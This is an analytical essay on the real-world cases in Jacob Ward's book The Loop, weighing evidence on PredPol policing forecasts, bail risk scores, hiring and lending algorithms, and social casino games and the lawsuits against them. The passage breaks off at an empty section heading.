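# The Real-World Cases in Jacob Ward's The Loop and How They Have Held Up

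## What The Loop argues and which systems it covers

Jacob Ward's *The Loop* (2022) is a non-fiction book about artificial intelligence and human decision-making. Ward, an American journalist, argues that software which finds patterns in people's past behaviour increasingly makes or steers many of their decisions, and that each round of steering leaves them with fewer options than the last. He calls this cycle the Loop. He supports his argument with reporting on systems already in use, including police patrol software, scores that help judges decide on bail, gambling-style phone games and an app that mediates between separated parents.

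Ward was technology correspondent for NBC News from 2018 to 2024 and had earlier edited *Popular Science*. According to the Omidyar Network's biographical page, *Jacob Ward*, he began the book during a 2018–19 fellowship at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, which may explain why so much of it concerns psychology. Hachette published it on 25 January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the book mostly covers an older kind of AI, programs that classify, score, rank and recommend. The original subtitle was *How Technology Is Creating a World Without Choices and How to Fight Back*. Hachette replaced "Technology" with "AI" for the American paperback, Ward's *The Loop* (2023), which it scheduled for 3 October 2023.

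Ward also advertises a new foreword on his website, without giving a date for it. The British bookshop Bookends does not mention one in its description of the 2023 paperback. Ward says the foreword covers what the book predicted, what it got right and what the current rush into AI means for the choices people have left. He does not say that it covers anything the book got wrong.

### Two kinds of thinking, three loops

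Ward's argument starts from a distinction that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In a summary of *The Loop* for the Next Big Idea Club, Ward treats them as two brains of different ages. The fast one, which he says is around 30 million years old, gets a person out of the room when a snake slides in. The slow one, which he says is no more than about 100,000 years old, invents law and art. Kahneman meant the labels as shorthand for two ways of thinking, not two organs, but Ward's argument doesn't depend on the anatomy or the dates.

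Ward's argument depends on two claims about how people use the two systems. The first is that people rely on System 1 most of the time while believing that they are using System 2. The second is that System 1, when under pressure and short of information, makes errors regular enough for researchers to predict with formulas. People who make the same mistake every time and take it for a reasoned decision are much easier to exploit than people who make random mistakes. In his Goodreads review of Ward's *The Loop* (2022), Richard Thompson points to a further claim in the book, that System 2 often fails to correct the error and supplies a plausible reason for it afterwards.

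Ward then describes three nested loops. The fullest account of them outside the book is *Book Review of The Loop* by AI and Faith, a group that discusses the ethics of AI in the light of religious traditions. The innermost loop is human behaviour, with its inherited shortcuts, dislike of uncertainty and habit of letting emotion settle important questions.

A second loop surrounds it, made up of businesses that collect data on those habits and profit from them. Behavioural scientists did much of the research to help people understand their own weaknesses, and companies now use it to exploit those weaknesses. Ward argues that knowing about a weakness gives little protection, so the only reliable defence is to stay away from the temptation.

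The outermost loop consists of decision-guidance systems, software that finds patterns in past behaviour and uses them to recommend or make a choice. Companies and governments adopt these systems for convenience, to save money and, in Ward's view, for some protection from legal blame.

Feedback closes this outer loop. Spotify, which Ward mentions in his summary, is a simple example. The software compares a listener's past plays with other people's and suggests songs that fit the pattern. The listener plays most of them because doing so takes no effort. The software treats those plays as new evidence of the listener's taste, so its next suggestions lean a little further in the same direction. According to AI and Faith, Ward calls this process "performativity", in which software offers new choices based on old decisions, and the resulting decisions strengthen the prediction and limit later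 choices.

Ward expects the cycle to coarsen behaviour as well as narrow it. He writes that nobody makes money selling to the slow, cautious brain, so companies aim at the fast one and collect data on how it responds. In an interview summarised by the San Francisco public radio station KQED, he said these data mostly show "the tribalism, the anthropomorphism, the gut feelings".

Ward also thinks people trust the software more than it deserves. His example is a program that tells dogs from cows. It uses whatever variables separate the two groups most easily, such as size, and contains no other information about either animal, yet an onlooker takes it for an expert on both. An employer or judge who makes the same mistake about a score comes to depend on a fairly simple sorting program that often nobody involved can explain.

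Readers describe the three loops differently. *Artificial Intelligence Didn't Write This* (2024), a blog review from May Day Bookstore, describes them as instinct, deliberation and the machine imitation of both. Ward's own wording, which another Goodreads reviewer quotes, fits AI and Faith's version better. He describes unconscious tendencies, people's failure to notice when someone analyses and plays on them, and then the addition of pattern-recognition technology.

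### What a case has to show

A single system counts as evidence for the Loop only if it changes what people do, they or their employers come to rely on it, and their later choices are narrower than they would have been without it.

Each link needs different evidence. Comparing people who use the system with similar people who do not would show whether it affects behaviour. Evidence of reliance would be a loss of skill, or an institution that can no longer do the job by other means. Narrowing is the hardest to establish, because someone has to measure the range of choices over time and estimate what it would have been without the system.

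Harm alone does not show that the Loop exists. A phone game can empty a player's bank account without narrowing anyone's tastes, and a biased score can keep a defendant in jail even if its output never returns to the software as data. Both harms would be serious, and Ward is right to report them.

The narrowing link drew the most pointed criticism from a deep-learning engineer who reviewed *The Loop* on NetGalley, a site that distributes advance copies of books. The engineer objected that recommendation software often helps people with unusual tastes find artists they would not otherwise have found, and that a recommendation does not by itself change anyone's taste. The engineer wanted studies in place of speculation, such as figures on what share of YouTube viewers search for something specific and what share let the next video play. Thompson reports the same experience with books and music.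 He also notes that Ward's own remedy is to add some disorder to the software's choices, or to "jam a fist into the pudding and scramble it a little bit". If a designer can widen the choices by changing the software, as this remedy assumes, then narrowing is a property of particular designs and cannot be assumed of all of them.

### The cases and how Ward reported them

Steve's Book Stuff's *ARC Review* describes the book as having two parts, the first on research into how people decide and the second on the systems that exploit it. The reviewer thought Ward covered the psychology better than the harm AI was already doing. The table below draws on Ward's summary and on reviewers' accounts, mainly Gabriel Nicholas's review for the *Washington Post*, part of which NetGalley reproduces.

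| System | Who uses it | Ward's reporting | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredPol, software that forecasts where crime will occur | Police departments | Rode along with officers on patrol | Anecdote |
| Scores for bail, hiring and lending | Judges, employers, lenders | Cited other people's cases and research | Published cases and studies |
| Social casino games, which sell chips but pay out no cash | Players and game companies | Interviewed addicted players; covered lawsuits | Anecdote and court record |
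| coParenter, a messaging and mediation app | Separated parents | Described the product | Product description |
| Wattpad, a story platform that picks promising work with algorithms | Writers, readers, publishers | Quoted interviews about measuring audiences | Interview statements |
| Automated weapons | Armed forces | Described systems in service | Description |
| Biometric identification in India | Government | None that reviewers mention | Publisher's description |
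| Social control in China | Government | None that reviewers mention | Publisher's description |

Ward's first-hand reporting is strongest on the police patrols and the casino games. A reporter can watch officers follow a map during a ride-along and learn from an interview what a game did to one player's savings. But Ward sought out the players because they were addicted, so readers can't tell from their stories how common addiction is. They also can't tell from a day in a patrol car what the officers would have done without the software.

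Professional reviewers thought Ward's examples did not always support his thesis. Hachette advertises the book with praise from Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who reviewed it for the *New York Times*, but the longer extract from her review on Book Marks' page for *The Loop* ends with the remark that "not all of his examples work". Nicholas thought the anecdotes showed AI to be ethically ambiguous, but that Ward used them to argue it was nearly always bad.

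The app for separated parents supports Nicholas's point, because it can apparently illustrate both the danger and the cure. In his summary, Ward uses it as an example of a market with the wrong priorities, contrasting it with software that could find apartments with lead paint, which would protect children but which nobody will pay for. AI and Faith lists apps that teach parents how to communicate among the hopeful examples in Ward's final chapters, along with a tool that shows homeowners in fire zones how to lower their insurance premiums.

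### India, China and automated weapons

Hachette's description of the 2022 edition puts three other cases first: "a biometric surveillance state in India", a social control system in China "that punishes deviant friendships", and the "risky multiple-choice simplicity of automated military action". Despite this prominence, reviewers give little sign that the first two play a large part in the book's argument. None of the thirty reader reviews displayed on Goodreads discusses India or China, and neither do the reviews from AI and Faith and May Day Bookstore. The publisher's description of the 2023 British paperback no longer names either country or includes the phrase about friendships, and refers only to "biometric surveillance states" that track people's movements and relationships.

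The Indian system is presumably Aadhaar, the national identity scheme, which links a number to a person's fingerprints, eye scans and photograph. The Jackson School of International Studies' *The Aadhaar Card* puts enrolment at around 1.2 billion people, so the publisher's "over a billion" is sound. The evidence that it tracks their movements is weaker. *Benign dataveillance* (Arora, 2019) describes a scheme that consolidates digital identities so that citizens can obtain welfare and other government services, and the Jackson School writes of its potential to become an oppressive tool. *Rahul Bhatia on Aadhaar, the RSS and India's democratic unravelling* (Srikanthan, 2025), an April 2025 magazine interview with a writer whose book covers the scheme, still describes the danger in its introduction as something the project *could* do. Aadhaar may well make people dependent, since a family that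 needs it to collect benefits cannot easily do without it, but an identity check is not a Loop, because confirming who someone is doesn't require predicting what they will choose next.

The Chinese case most likely refers to the Social Credit System, a government programme for recording how far people and companies can be trusted. The specific claim about friendships would fit Ward's thesis well, because people who feared for their standing would drop some friends and their social world would shrink. But it needs evidence from people living under the system. Schroeder (2022), in *Aadhaar and the Social Credit System*, wrote in the year Ward's book came out that there was still little research on how India's or China's system worked in practice. The friendship claim comes from the publisher's copy, and without a documented rule or punishment it should not count as evidence for the Loop.

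Automated weapons are more clearly part of the book. Among the systems that work as intended, May Day Bookstore's reviewer lists software on ships and aircraft that recognises an incoming missile and responds in a split second. Such weapons were in use long before Ward wrote the book. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz says that around 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, including the Phalanx, a shipboard gun that an algorithm can fire when there are too many threats for its crew to handle.

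More recent uses of AI go well beyond missile defence. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, discuss the war in Iran as America's first full-scale AI war and report that fully autonomous weapons are already in testing. They add that key details remain hidden, including which decisions the military has automated. Anyone judging the military's reliance on AI would need those details. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) comes closest to the publisher's phrase about multiple choice. The advocacy group argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in the field. On that view, engineers and procurement officers narrow an operator's choices in advance, and no cycle of learned habits is necessary.

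### Ward's own verdict

Ward writes of the book on his website, "Everything it warned about has since arrived." He was a little more guarded on the podcast Keen On America three years after publication. According to the programme notes, he felt "moderately vindicated but more pessimistic" and admitted that the advice on how to fight back was the book's weakest part.

If "arrived" means that companies and governments now use AI for a great many decisions, few people would dispute the verdict. But Ward describes his forecast as a spiral of "mania, eroded skills, and lost choices", which concerns what happens to people after the software spreads. In a passage that Nicholas quotes, Ward expects humans to become "distracted, obedient, helpless" within "a generation or two", so four years is too short for that part of the warning to have come true or failed. At most, the process can have started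 by 2026, and the evidence for that has to come from the individual systems.

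## Predictive policing, bail scores, hiring and lending

Ward rode along with police officers as they patrolled places that PredPol had picked. PredPol was one of the first and most widely used American products for predictive policing, which means using past crime records to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. Ward asked what would happen once police budgets assumed that "a software subscription can replace the need to pay overtime for detectives". He worried that departments would come to rely on the software. A department that has cut its detectives' hours cannot easily restore them, and Nicholas, in his review, takes the book's lesson to be that AI is hard to remove once an institution has adopted it.

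But PredPol suggested where to patrol and did nothing to solve past crimes, so it could displace detectives only by competing with them for money. In some places it cost little. Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, paid $20,500 for the first year, according to *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), an investigation by The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that covers technology.

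### How PredPol turned past crimes into patrol boxes

PredPol used three facts about each past crime: its type, its place and its time. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the model, which they borrowed from the study of earthquakes. A large earthquake makes further ones more likely nearby for a while, and a burglary does something similar to a street. The software divided a city into boxes 150 metres across and calculated an expected crime rate for each:

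λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

λ(t) is the crime rate the model predicts for a box at time t, and μ is the box's steady background rate. The sum adds a temporary increase for each earlier crime in the box, which occurred at time tᵢ. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades. If μ is 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.1 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary raises the predicted rate from 0.02 to 0.03, and about half of that increase is gone after a week.

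In Los Angeles, the software re-estimated these quantities every night from the previous 365 days of crime reports and ranked the boxes. Commanders printed a map of the top 20 boxes for each shift, and officers were to "get in the box" whenever they had time to spare.

The software updated every night, but most of its boxes stayed in place. In the city's Southwest Division, 97% of them reappeared the next day and 62% were still there a month later. The human analyst doing the same job repeated only 27% from one day to the next. The software kept sending officers to the same streets, so it matters more whether their visits affected the next forecast.

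### The feedback loop and the company's reply

In a feedback loop, a process's output becomes its later input, so an early imbalance can grow. For example, two districts might have equal crime, but police have 60 past records from district A and 40 from district B. They always patrol the district with more records and log 10 incidents a week there. After ten weeks, they have 160 records from A and 40 from B, so A's share has risen from 60% to 80% although crime is still equal.

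This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the patrol always goes to the top-ranked district. If officers instead divided their time in proportion to the records, they would log six incidents a week in A and four in B, and A's share would stay at 60%. PredPol's ranking is closer to always patrolling the top district, since a box just below the cut-off gets no recommended patrol. The second assumption is that only incidents that officers find are added to the records.

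PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, disputed that second assumption. He told The Markup, for its article *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), that the company used crimes "as reported to the police by the victims themselves". A victim reports a stolen car whether or not a patrol is nearby. The table adds 10 such reports a week in each district to the example.

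| What enters the records | A after ten weeks | B after ten weeks | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only incidents that patrols find | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Only victims' reports | 160 | 140 | 53% |
| Both | 260 | 140 | 65% |

The early tilt fades if the data comes only from victims' reports and grows if it also includes crimes that patrols discover, though A's share can never pass two-thirds. MacDonald's reply is therefore a good one for burglary and car theft, which patrols seldom discover, provided that the data really came from victims.

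According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated crime programmes, PredPol's inputs included incidents that police discovered. The deputy police chief in Elgin, Illinois, told The Markup that the algorithm was given incidents that led to arrests at a low-income housing complex, a few of them for trespassing, along with emergency calls. Four police agencies also used PredPol to forecast drug crimes, against the company's advice.

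Victims' reports are also skewed. Federal surveys show that police learned of only 40% of violent crimes in 2020, and that White victims are less likely to report violence than Black or Latino victims. This uneven reporting would skew the forecasts even if patrols had no effect on the data, but it would not make the skew grow.

### Trials and simulations

The best evidence for PredPol is a field trial by Mohler and colleagues, two of whom co-founded the company. It covered 510 days across three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day an analyst and the software both made a map, and officers received one of the two at random. The maps looked alike, and the officers did not know there were two kinds.

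The software forecast crime better than the analysts but still missed most of it. In Southwest Division, on days when officers did not receive its map, its boxes contained 4.7% of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. The analyst's boxes contained 2.1% under the same conditions, and random boxes would have contained about 1%.

Its effect on crime is harder to judge. Mohler and colleagues report that patrols using the software's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols using the analysts' maps had less than half that effect, too little to distinguish from chance. CrimeSolutions rates the method "Promising" based on this one trial and specifies that the 7.4% is per 1,000 minutes of patrol. That figure comes from a statistical model of crime and patrol time, and a simple count shows less difference. Foothill Division had 62 days of each kind, with 346 of the targeted crimes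 on software days and 347 on analyst days. One division is too small to rule out a real benefit, though any benefit there would have been easy for police to miss.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac used a 2016 simulation to look for the feedback loop. Isaac (2018) explains in *Human in the Loop* that they ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crime. They also used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived, and compared that estimate with the police records. Police had recorded 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard than elsewhere, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*, but the survey suggested that people used drugs all over the city. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where both researchers worked, concluded in *Predictive Policing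 Reinforces Police Bias* that the software would have sent police back to communities they were already over-policing.

One objection to the simulation is that PredPol advised against forecasting drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the simulation used drug crime because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police. She adds that the loop can start from unbiased data, because even representative records become unrepresentative if officers find additional crimes wherever the software sends them. The math is correct, but the simulation assumes that officers go where the software sends them and find more crime there. Only data from real patrols could show whether they do either.

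The developers also tested their Los Angeles trial for racial bias. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found that people of colour were arrested at about the same rate whether the software or an analyst had chosen the boxes. However, the software and the analysts could both have inherited the same skew from the same records. Another 2018 study led by a PredPol founder estimated that in Indianapolis the algorithm would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as White residents. The researchers found a way to even this out that made the predictions somewhat less accurate, but the company did not adopt it.

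### What happened in police departments

In 2021 The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million PredPol forecasts that they had found on an unsecured server. The forecasts were for 38 American police agencies. The neighbourhoods with the most forecasts had larger Black, Latino and low-income populations than their cities as a whole. The software forecast 2,900 crimes in 29 months around the Elgin housing complex, and 154 in a mostly White area about four miles away.

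These figures show where the software predicted crime, but not whether officers followed its predictions. The evidence on that question goes against the Loop. For the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, The Markup (2021) found that arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime there that day. Many of these areas already had high arrest rates, so the software seems mostly to have recommended places where police were going anyway. Nearly all departments refused to release patrol records, so the software may have had effects that arrest data don't capture.

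Plainfield did release them. Officers there visited only 129 of 23,760 forecast locations, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. Because patrols had little chance to deter crime, The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) could compare the forecasts with later crime reports. Fewer than 100 of the 23,631 forecasts without a patrol visit matched a reported crime, a success rate below 0.5%.

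That number makes the software look worse than it was. Police recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in the period, so even if each had matched one forecast, the success rate would have been about 1.4%. A fairer measure is the share of crimes that the software predicted, which was 34 out of 336, or 10%. This is still poor for a system that issued 80 forecasts a day, each covering nearly 12 hours.

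Plainfield's captain told The Markup that the department dropped the software because it rarely used it, if at all. Elgin also dropped it. Its police chief had written in a 2019 thesis that many officers thought they could make similar predictions from their own experience. A presentation at the National Academies lists deskilling, or losing an ability by relying on a tool to exercise it for you, among the concerns about predictive policing, but Elgin's officers give no sign of it.

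Los Angeles, PredPol's first partner, stopped using the software in 2020. The police department blamed its budget, but its inspector general had been unable to tell whether the software worked, and activists had protested against it. Milpitas and Tracy in California, Piscataway in New Jersey and West Springfield in Massachusetts also stopped using it. By December 2021, only 15 of the 38 agencies were still customers, and two of those were paying for software they no longer used. Nicholas's summary of the book is wrong for this product at least, because police departments removed it without much difficulty.

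### After PredPol

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in March 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to a patrol-management product called ResourceRouter. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's forecasting code, but it had owned a rival program, HunchLab, since 2018. The digital rights group EFF warns that when companies bundle products this way, a city that buys one tool can end up with several, without proper oversight. Ward's worry about dependence may apply more to a bundle than it did to PredPol, because a department that wants the gunshot detector has a reason to keep the whole package.

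Some alternatives give police and cities more options. HunchLab's creator said his company had tried to weaken the feedback loop by evening out the number of forecasts across neighbourhoods. Newark, New Jersey, used risk terrain modelling, a method of finding features of a place that are associated with crime, and found that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces.

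The main legal change since then came on 2 February 2025, when the EU's AI Act began banning systems that predict solely from profiling or personality traits whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, so it would not apply to a product like PredPol.

### Bail scores

A pretrial risk assessment is a score that estimates whether an arrested person will miss court or be rearrested if released before trial. The New Mexico Legislature's *Transparency and Fairness in Algorithms and Criminal Justice* (2020) contrasts two. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine factors, such as age, past convictions and missed court dates. COMPAS uses a questionnaire and interview with 137 items, and its formula is a trade secret.

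Kentucky has used such scores since 1976 and later added explicit recommendations to them. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail* describes how the economist Alex Albright used this change to separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the scores. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright reports that a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions about 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation take less of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. The title of Feiner (2024), *Judges are using algorithms to justify doing what they already want*, gives a more cynical explanation. Both can be right, since a judge may want to release someone but do so only when a recommendation reduces the risk of blame.

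A risk score can influence judges without improving their decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that seeing it did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge.

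Bail scores support Ward's argument better than PredPol does, because they changed judges' decisions. Institutions also used them to protect themselves from blame, as he expected. But in Kentucky the measured change was towards leniency. A harmful loop is possible where the scores lead judges to detain more people. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found in 2018 that detention before trial makes a conviction more likely, mainly because detained people plead guilty more often. A conviction can then raise the person's next score.

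### Facial recognition and scores for jobs, loans and insurance

May Day Bookstore's reviewer describes the book's coverage of police facial recognition in general terms, without naming a product. WHYY's *Biased Intelligence* illustrates the harm with the case of Nijeer Parks, a Black man whom New Jersey police arrested after a false match, although he had a receipt showing that he had been elsewhere. The EU's AI Act has restricted live facial recognition by police in public places since February 2025, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats. False matches like the one against Parks come from searching a stored photograph after the event, which the Act regulates but does not ban. Such searches fit Ward's argument that people trust software more than it deserves, but not the Loop as a whole, because the software identifies a face without learning anything about people's choices.

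The same reviewer lists software that assesses job applicants, borrowers, tenants and people seeking insurance, again without naming a vendor. Legal action has gone further here. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley's age-discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens job applications, proceed as a nationwide collective action. The judge ruled on who could join the case, not on whether Workday had discriminated. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims that its automated lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Mistakes in these scores can also go unnoticed, because a lender never learns whether a person it rejected would have repaid. But Ward thinks scores can help people too. He proposes that home insurers use 30 inputs instead of a few broad facts and tell owners which improvements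 would lower their risk.

### Cathy O'Neil's objection

In her *New York Times* review of Ward's book, O'Neil agreed that police use of facial recognition and pretrial risk assessment should make people wary of trusting AI, but thought most readers do not expect such systems to target them soon. She put this down to a bias in how people see themselves, and concluded that Ward was "fighting an uphill battle". Her remark that "not all of his examples work" followed this argument.

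Many of those readers are right about their own risk from predictive policing. The Markup estimated that PredPol's forecasts could have affected patrols for more than one in 33 US residents between 2018 and 2021, but many Whiter and better-off neighbourhoods went years without a single forecast. Ward can still appeal to a sense of fairness in readers from those neighbourhoods, but an appeal to their self-interest will probably fail. Hiring and lending scores suit his purpose better because almost anyone may apply for a job or a loan.

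PredPol is also a weak example because the people it harmed were not the people whose habits it learned. Its data reflected how police recorded crime and which victims called them, while the burden of extra patrols fell on residents, who had not chosen the software and often did not know about it. The Loop is supposed to work by exploiting a person's own habits. These residents experienced something closer to ordinary unequal policing, with software predicting where to patrol.

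## Casino-style phone games and the lawsuits against them

Social casino games let people gamble for chips they can never cash out. They fit the Loop better than predictive policing does, because the software learns the habits of the same people who pay. *Dangerous by Design*, a February 2026 report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, puts the market at about $9 billion.

### How the games make money

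A new player receives free chips and bets them, usually on a slot machine. Wins pay out in more chips. A player who runs out can wait for the next free handout or buy a package of chips, which in DoubleDown Casino can cost as much as $499.99. Unlike a real casino, a social casino loses no money when somebody hits the jackpot, because it pays in chips that the player can only use to keep betting.

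The operators also have more freedom over the odds. Glenn Walcott, then president of DoubleDown Interactive, told a reporter in 2011 that "we change the odds just for fun", which he said would land a Las Vegas operator in jail. Edelson PC's *Class Action Complaint* (2021) argues on the players' behalf that the games set wins and losses to maximise addiction. Walcott admitted that the company altered the odds, but not that it did so for particular players or to keep them hooked.

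Most players probably spend little. According to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, more than 150,000 residents use 16 of these apps every month, and Washingtonians have lost more than $225 million to the companies behind them since September 2020. If the number of players held steady, that averages about $23 per player per month. But some players lost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the companies have good reason to focus on the few who spend heavily.

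The industry calls its biggest spenders "whales", as real casinos do. In 2019 PBS NewsHour obtained leaked documents showing how one company tracked its VIP players by their Facebook IDs, watched their play and prodded them to keep spending. Software picked out likely future whales from signs such as larger bets or frequent play. But people did much of the prodding. Players suing Big Fish Games described VIP "hosts" who phoned and emailed them and gave them free chips, according to Top Class Actions. Donna Reed, who believed she had spent at least $30,000 on Jackpot Party Casino, swore in a court declaration that its maker had sent her Christmas gifts, including a robe and bath bombs.

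### Finding the spenders

In Pedersen's interview *Jacob Ward on Artificial Intelligence and a World of Narrowing Choices*, Ward describes how companies find such players. At a party, he met a former Facebook consultant whose job was to sell casino games to the people most likely to spend money on them. The consultant combined geofencing, which filters people by location, with predictions from Facebook's data.

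This is a second-hand story from an unnamed man, but Meta, Facebook's parent company, has published success stories that support much of it. DoubleU Games used Facebook's "lookalike" tool, which finds users who resemble a group of existing players. Meta also reported that in another casino game, Scatter Slots, the 35% of players who logged in through Facebook generated 71% of the revenue. Keener players may be more willing to connect an account, so this doesn't show that the login made them spend. The success stories that the Tech Transparency Project describes don't mention geographic filters, so that detail rests on Ward's account.

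DoubleDown told investors that it estimates the "expected value of a player" and adjusts its advertising budget accordingly. If one new player in a hundred spends $1,000 and the rest spend nothing, each new player is worth $10 on average, or $7 after the 30% commission that platforms such as Facebook take. If better targeting raises the number of big spenders to two in a hundred, the company can pay up to $14 to attract each player. The company can do this calculation without looking for addicts, but a rich player's spending counts the same as that of an addicted player who can't afford the losses.

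### How much of this is AI?

The deep-learning engineer who reviewed the book on NetGalley complained that Ward gets technical ideas wrong. For example, the engineer said Ward presents supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, as reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. The complaint was not specifically about casino games, but it is a reason to ask which parts of that business need AI at all.

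The lookalike tool is the clearest case of machine learning, because it finds patterns across a huge number of users and predicts who will behave like them. The evidence for machine learning inside the games is vaguer. The Express Tribune's *Woman loses life savings, sues casino-style app* quotes DoubleDown as saying its tools "dissect their playing behavior on a granular level", which could describe a sophisticated model or a few simple rules. A casino manager could spot a customer who has started betting more, and casinos were tracking gamblers with loyalty cards before these apps existed. The free chips, gifts and phone calls are ordinary game design and salesmanship.

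The games mainly illustrate Ward's second loop, in which businesses study people's weaknesses and profit from them. They are weaker evidence for the third, in which people hand decisions to software.

### The players and their records

Ward interviewed people addicted to the games. Nicholas's review describes such players as often poor and in dark places in their lives, and as having spent tens of thousands of dollars, but names none of them. NBC News, Ward's employer at the time, also interviewed 21 people who said they were hooked, in 2020 according to Anderman (2021). One was a nurse from Houston who, with her husband, had spent about $150,000 on a game called Jackpot Magic, according to the repost in Stare Into The Lights My Pretties' *Addicted To Losing*. In April 2021 NBC News reported further losses of between $10,000 and $400,000.

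Many players have given similar accounts in court. Ben Kramer, from Redmond, Washington, played DoubleDown Casino for nearly 50 hours a week and lost more than $220,000. An Illinois woman in the same lawsuit said she had spent about $240,000 and had to find a job at 70. Crosscut's *‘My reality became the app’* (2020) takes its title from the words of Suzie Kelly, who sued Big Fish.

Some of the same people appear in both the journalism and the lawsuits, so the two are not independent evidence. Kathleen Wilkinson, the woman in the Express Tribune's headline, was one of the three players who sued Facebook that month. Several of the sworn statements give only estimates, with phrases such as "I believe I have spent".

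Purchases leave payment records, so lawyers can check the amounts, which they can't do for most stories about addiction. The Big Fish settlement based each person's payment on how much they had lost. After a later trial against High 5 Games, the players' lawyers said at least one person had lost more than a million dollars.

These records can show that the losses were real, but not that they were typical. *Social Casinos*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, puts the share of Americans addicted to any kind of gambling at only 1%. At that rate, a company with millions of players can still do a lot of damage, particularly if it is good at finding people with an addiction.

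### Why the chips count as gambling

In his final chapters, Ward takes hope from legal victories over the makers of casino games, according to AI and Faith. The most important victory depends on how Washington State defines gambling. Fenwick's *Pixels, Pennies, and Punishments* explains that under state law, a person gambles by risking a "thing of value" on a game of chance, with the understanding that they will receive a thing of value if a certain outcome occurs. The companies argued that their chips were worth nothing because players could not cash them out.

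Cheryl Kater, who had lost more than $1,000 worth of chips in Big Fish Casino, sued its owner, Churchill Downs, in 2015. A district court dismissed her case, but the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in March 2018. According to Midpage's *Cheryl Kater v. Churchill Downs*, the court reasoned that chips extend the privilege of playing, which would otherwise cost money, so winning chips means winning something of value. Justia's *Kater v. Churchill Downs Inc* (2018) reports that another Washington law lets people recover what they lose at illegal gambling, so Kater could seek the value of her chips from Churchill Downs.

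The ruling was narrower than its consequences might suggest. The court decided the case on the pleadings, so it assumed Kater's factual claims were true. Manatt's *Plaintiff Rolls a Win in Ninth Circuit Gambling Opinion* notes that the court also stressed Washington's "broad definition" of a thing of value. Bloomberg Law's *Virtual Casino Chips Have Real Value Under Gambling Law* (2018) reports that another appeals court and three district courts had reached the opposite conclusion about in-game items under other gambling laws.

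The lawsuits challenge the business that Ward dislikes but not the predictive software that worries him, because their legal theory doesn't depend on prediction or addiction. A crude slot-machine app could be just as illegal even if it used no data about its players. A game that analyzed its players' behavior closely would probably be legal if it never charged for chips.

### What the companies paid

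| Company and game | Outcome | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churchill Downs and Aristocrat (Big Fish Casino) | Settlement | $155 million | Final approval, February 2021 |
| Playtika and Caesars (Slotomania and others) | Settlement | $38 million | Final approval, February 2021 |
| Huuuge (Huuuge Casino) | Settlement | $6.5 million | Final approval, February 2021 |
| DoubleDown and IGT (DoubleDown Casino) | Settlement | About $415 million | Final approval, June 2023 |
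| High 5 Games (High 5 Casino) | Jury verdict | $24.9 million | February 2025 |
| Playstudios (casino games) | Settlement | $3 million | Open to claims, September 2026 |

Churchill Downs paid $124 million of the Big Fish settlement, and Aristocrat, which had bought the company in 2018, paid the rest, GeekWire reported. The man who sued Playtika had lost only about $10, according to Bloomberg Government's *Playtika, Caesars Settle Illegal Gambling Suit For $38 Million* (2021). Justia's *Benson v. Double Down Interactive, LLC et al* lists lawyers' fees of $121.485 million, or about 29.3% of the fund, which implies a DoubleDown total of about $415 million. Truth in Advertising gives the date of final approval. The Playstudios settlement covers players in only some states, according to Gendron's *Claim your share of the Playstudios US casino gaming app settlement* (2026).

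High 5 was the first of these companies to face a jury. A judge had already ruled that its games were illegal gambling, so the jury decided only how much the company owed. Edelson PC's *Nearly $25 Million Verdict Follows Landmark Court Ruling* (2025) breaks the award into nearly $18 million for the players' losses and about $7 million in extra damages. Edelson says earlier settlements in its cases total more than $650 million.

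### Whether the games changed

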